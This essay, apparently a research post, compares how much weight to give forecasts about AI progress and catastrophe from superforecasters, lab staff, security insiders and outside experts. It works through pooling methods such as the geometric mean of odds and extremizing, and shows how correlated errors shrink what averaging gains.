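Economists' defenders can reply that events have so far gone the way economists expected. AI has improved very fast, but GDP and employment have not changed much. Economists deserve only a little credit for this, because Todd and most other forecasters expected the same. If an economist had put the chance of little visible change by late 2026 at 95%, and somebody expecting an upheaval in the 2030s had put it at 85%, the outcome would be only 1.12 times as likely on the economist's view. Economists would deserve more credit if the economy still looked ordinary several years after AI could do most office work.

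Economists have less to offer on catastrophe. They can say how competition might tempt companies to skimp on safety, or how fast firms would hand decisions to machines, but economics doesn't cover whether the machines would then try to keep control.

### Famous scientists and commentators

The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from individuals, and they cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, at above 95%. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, yet their estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so we can't decide whose estimate is right by eminence alone. The figures are also hard to compare because some people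 mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control.

Hardly any of these estimates can be scored while there is still time to use the result. A 10% chance of extinction over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 0.5% a year. Ten years without extinction would favour someone who gave no chance of it over someone who gave 10% by a ratio of only about 1.05. A 95% chance over 20 years is easier to test, because it implies about 14% a year, and five years without extinction would count against it by about 2 to 1. But most of the worried people expect the risk to jump when AI passes some level of ability, so years without extinction before that point would not count against their forecasts.

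A warning without a number or a date is harder still to use. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He has thought about the problem for many years, so his change of tone deserves attention. But a "meaningful risk" could be 2% or 30%, and if nothing has happened by 2028, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning was mistaken.

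Commentators' claims are easier to check when they are about what AI will be able to do. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people in July 2025 to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. One exchange doesn't establish a track record, and Todd was looking for people who had foreseen a success. Failed predictions by technology executives are also easy to find.

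### The same tests for the favoured groups

Each reason for discounting these experts applies to at least one of the groups that are supposed to replace them.

| Reason for a discount | Usual target | Favoured group with the same problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underestimated AI progress | Machine learning researchers | Superforecasters |
| Answers change with the method of asking | Machine learning researchers | Superforecasters |
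| Beliefs led people into the group | Safety researchers | Lab staff |
| Relies on how slowly things changed before | Economists | Superforecasters |
| Estimates nobody can score in time | Famous individuals | All three, on catastrophe |

Superforecasters have one clear advantage over machine learning researchers: each has a long record of scored forecasts, which shows good calibration on political questions. But the XPT's experts forecast AI progress more accurately than its superforecasters did, so it would be inconsistent to ignore researchers because they missed the advances in mathematics and then rely on superforecasters for a date. The way a question is asked also affects superforecasters' answers. When they reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report, their overall estimate of the risk was five times what their answers to the separate steps implied.

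The comparison between lab staff and safety researchers is closer. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then. Staff have direct experience to draw on, since 59% of them said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. But people who expect such advances are also more likely to join Anthropic, and many of its staff own shares in it. Independent safety researchers are self-selected too, but most have less to gain financially if AI succeeds. Self-selection is at least as good a reason to distrust lab staff as it is to distrust safety researchers, and the staff's remaining advantage is that they see new models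 first.

National security insiders have largely escaped this criticism because so few have given their views in public. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside specialists. Its report, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says that most expected systems resembling AGI within a few years. They were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

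Those answers are about as alarming as the ones from the safety summit, and they have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they don't represent security professionals in general. Some were academics or technical experts and may have had no access to secrets. But the survey does weaken Tyler Cowen's argument from silence, because many of its 111 respondents, who work on such questions, said they were worried when asked.

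## How to combine forecasts from groups that share information

Relying only on the group with the fewest faults usually wastes information. Suppose group A's forecasts typically miss by 1 unit and group B's by 1.5, neither group leans consistently in one direction, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Giving A 77% of the weight and B 23% cuts the typical miss to about 0.93, so B helps despite being the worse forecaster. The weights matter, though, because a plain average would typically miss by 1.02, slightly more than A alone.

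In this example, B deserves some weight unless the correlation between A's and B's errors reaches two-thirds, the ratio of A's typical error to B's. So showing that AI specialists forecast better isn't enough to support Larsen's case for ignoring superforecasters. The superforecasters would also have to be much worse or mostly repeat the specialists' mistakes.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose superforecasters give some AI disaster a 1% chance, AI experts outside the labs give it 5%, and frontier lab staff give it 15%. These figures are invented. Their mean is 7% and their median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root:

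(1/99 × 5/95 × 15/85)^(1/3) ≈ 0.045

That is odds of about 1 to 22, or a probability of about 4.3%.

The methods differ most in how they treat very low forecasts. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only to 6.7% and the median would stay at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 2.1%. A single forecast of zero would make that geometric mean zero. This sensitivity is an advantage if the superforecasters can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, but if they can't, it lets a careless answer dominate the result.

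In theory, the geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether groups update on new evidence before or after pooling. If everyone agrees that a discovery triples the odds of disaster, the pooled forecast rises from 4.3% to 12% either way. With the arithmetic mean, the forecast rises to 17.1% if the groups update first and 18.4% if they pool first.

The geometric mean of odds has also done fairly well in practice. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. It beat both the mean and the median, and a version that moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1 did better still. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138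 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, which was a bigger gain than changing the formula. Using recent forecasts probably matters even more on AI, where superforecasters have changed their views a lot since 2022.

Contrary to some other tests, the blog post *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that the ordinary mean beat the geometric mean however many forecasts were pooled. However, it seems to have used the geometric mean of probabilities rather than of odds.

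There is also a good argument for the mean in some cases. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the reader should say 5.5%, the mean, rather than 3.2%, the geometric mean of odds. This fits the dispute about AI catastrophe fairly well, because the two sides have read much the same evidence and disagree about whether history is any guide to the risk. For the invented disaster, 7% is therefore about as defensible as 4.3%, and a careful reader would report both.

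### Pushing the pool towards the extremes

The Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give another reason to do this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can overstate it by only one point but can understate it by much more, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, but it is still too cautious if people keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they are missing information.

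The usual correction raises the pooled odds to a power. Baron and colleagues use 2.5 as an illustration, but they also found cases where the best power was below 1, which means the pooled forecast was already too extreme.

Some theory supports pushing an average forecast modestly toward the extremes. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that when forecasters know different things, a small push is more likely to improve one common kind of average than to worsen it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves a similar advantage over plain averaging for forecasts of quantities. But analysts still have to choose the size of the push, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that this gives them an extra number to adjust. In the Metaculus test, a power of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged and worsened the logarithmic score.

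For rare events, it can be unclear even whether to adjust the average forecast up or down. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give tomorrow a 30% chance of rain on average, they have seen signs of rain, so the pooled forecast should be higher than 30%, further from the usual 20%. Moving it away from 50% instead would wrongly lower it.

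Nobody knows the equivalent of the 20% for an AI catastrophe. Pushing the invented 4.3% away from 50% with a power of 2.5 gives about 0.04%, while pushing it away from a starting point of 1% with the same power gives about 30%. The correction isn't safe to use on this question because it can produce either figure, depending on the starting point.

### Errors that don't cancel

Averaging works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. When people make the same mistake, it stays in the average however many of them there are. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r with each other, the number of independent forecasters who would do as well is

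effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | Most that any number could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A hundred colleagues whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent people, and the last 90 add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

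Readers should therefore average the forecasts within each group first, then average across groups, instead of giving every forecast equal weight. Suppose 100 lab employees and 10 superforecasters are all equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between groups. Averaging all 110 forecasts is as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent ones. Averaging the two group averages is as accurate as averaging 3.2 independent forecasts, even though it gives each superforecaster ten times the weight of each employee.

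The correlation that matters is between forecasters' errors. Their opinions can also correlate because they share good evidence, as when two people forecast rain because both can see a storm. Measuring the correlation between errors requires known outcomes, so Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert estimates that could later be checked. The accuracy of one expert's central estimate depended only modestly on the accuracy of the others'. That is encouraging, but Cooke also found a few enormous errors, which can make an average unreliable even when the experts are fairly independent.

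The correlation between the groups' errors may be higher for AI. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both forecast too low on most of the capability questions that have resolved, so averaging their forecasts would have removed little of the error. For catastrophe there are no outcomes to calculate a correlation from, so a reader has to guess it from how people formed their views.

### Who shares sources with whom

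The table gives rough judgements about how much pairs of groups rely on the same material.

| Pair | Probable overlap | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab staff and independent safety researchers | High | They read the same papers, comment on each other's drafts and move between the same employers |
| Superforecasters and AI experts | High on capabilities, lower on catastrophe | They follow the same benchmarks but start from different assumptions about history |
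| Lab staff and national security insiders | Moderate on current models, low on foreign governments | Companies give models to official testers, but only agencies have intercepts |
| Superforecasters and national security insiders | Fairly low on governments' plans | Both read the news, but only insiders see classified reports |
| Academic machine learning researchers and national security insiders | Low | They have different training, colleagues and evidence |

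Agreement between academics and security officials should count as stronger evidence than agreement between lab staff and safety researchers. Academics and security officials share less information, so they are less likely to make the same mistake, though that doesn't make either group accurate.

It can be hard to tell from outside when forecasters are relying on the same opinions. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums that discuss AI risk said whose views they relied on most about when advanced AI would arrive. They named Ajeya Cotra more often than anyone except themselves. Cotra has written that she defers heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research on the same subject. Someone who polled the forum users, Cotra and the engineers could count the engineers' opinion three times.

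### Weights for three questions

A group's weight should depend on the question, because its record and its access to information help more with some questions than with others. The weights below are judgements, and a reasonable person could change most of them by ten points. "Outside experts" are machine learning, safety and policy researchers who don't work at frontier labs.

| Question | Superforecasters | Lab staff | Security insiders | Outside experts |
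| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI reliably complete day-long software tasks within a year? | 25% | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Would the US government restrict the release of such a model? | 40% | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 35% | 20% | 15% | 30% |

On the software tasks, lab staff get the most weight because they may already have used a better model and know what their company will train next. That weight is limited because many own shares in the company and few state forecasts precisely enough to score. The outside experts had the better record on AI in the XPT, while superforecasters are better calibrated in general, so the two groups get equal weight. Security insiders get little weight because official test results tend to become public quickly.

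Superforecasters come first on questions about what a government will decide within a year or so, because they earned the title by predicting similar events. National security insiders come next because they may know what officials are preparing, although Friedman's survey suggests making their near-certain forecasts less extreme. Outside experts include people who study regulation closely. Lab staff know what the government has asked of their company, but they also have a stake in the decision.

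The weights for catastrophe are closer to equal because no group has a relevant track record. Lab staff and outside experts together get half the weight, since many of them share sources. Superforecasters get the largest single share because their errors are probably the least like everyone else's, provided the reader uses their recent forecasts, not those from 2022. Insiders get some weight because wars and stolen models could contribute to a catastrophe, but they have published hardly any probabilities, so a reader has to divide their share among the other groups.

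If we leave out the insiders and apply the catastrophe weights to the invented forecasts of 1%, 5% and 15%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.4%. It would rise to 5.7% if we used the weights for the first question, which favour lab staff, or if we kept the catastrophe weights and took an ordinary mean instead. So a large change in the weights matters about as much as a change in the pooling method, and either effect is small compared with the 15-fold gap between the lowest and highest forecasts.

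Seeing which group persuades the other can help decide how much weight to give each group's forecasts. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Explosives experts would mostly have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Lewis suggests checking whether the two groups had talked and which one changed its mind. On the timing of AGI, superforecasters have moved towards the experts, which supports giving experts more weight on capabilities, though superforecasters may have moved more because of events than because of the experts' arguments. On catastrophe, neither side moved much after months of discussion, so this test gives no reason to favour either.

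### Deferring and thinking for oneself

Lewis thinks people who form views about AI risk should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, Beatrice is 40% sure, and they are equally good judges with the same evidence, a bystander would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake. On most subjects, some people also know far more, and anyone who rejects these experts' view as biased needs to explain why the same bias doesn't affect amateurs.

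When people announce their adjusted views, others can give some opinions too much weight. Suppose Charlie's own view is also 40%. The average of the three original opinions is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, Charlie will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%, which gives Adam's opinion one and a half times the weight it has in the average of the originals.

Deferring to the average guess can waste much of a large group's knowledge. A reader commenting on the forum version of *in defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining what they see with the average guess so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. If everyone weights the two equally, the average of a hundred guesses is only about as accurate as the average of 42 independent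 ones. Lewis, like Larsen, worries that people who only defer produce few new ideas.

Some people conclude that they should act on their own view as well as report it. A commenter on *Independent impressions* argues that if everyone in a community chooses research projects this way, the community will spread its effort across the possibilities roughly in line with its members' combined beliefs. If they all act on the same pooled view, too many may prepare for the most likely scenario. This is a decent argument for choosing research topics, where one person's mistake does little harm and others are trying something else, but a poor one for releasing a dangerous model, because a single developer who wrongly thinks it safe could harm everybody. Lewis's impression is that even the best contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not.

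The usual compromise is for each person to keep one estimate based on their own reasoning and another that also accounts for other people's views. The forum page *Independent impression* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who complained in a blog comment that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person holds before considering anyone else's. Lewis recommends publishing the first estimate, so that others can pool it without counting anyone twice, and using the second for decisions. For example, Adam would say, "I think it's 80%, but allowing for Beatrice I'd bet at 60%."

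One commenter on the forum post *broad timelines* gives a forecast close to a personal view, to avoid "deference cascades". The forecast is a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter says that taking other people's views into account would make the forecast somewhat wider and its median later. But the commenter finds it hard to separate the personal view from other people's, because it came from talking to many people.

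Most people have no personal view to separate from the forecasts they rely on, because they have never had time to study the subject. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advises them to name the people they rely on instead of just giving a date. A listener who hears "2040, because that's what Metaculus says" knows not to count it as a second opinion.
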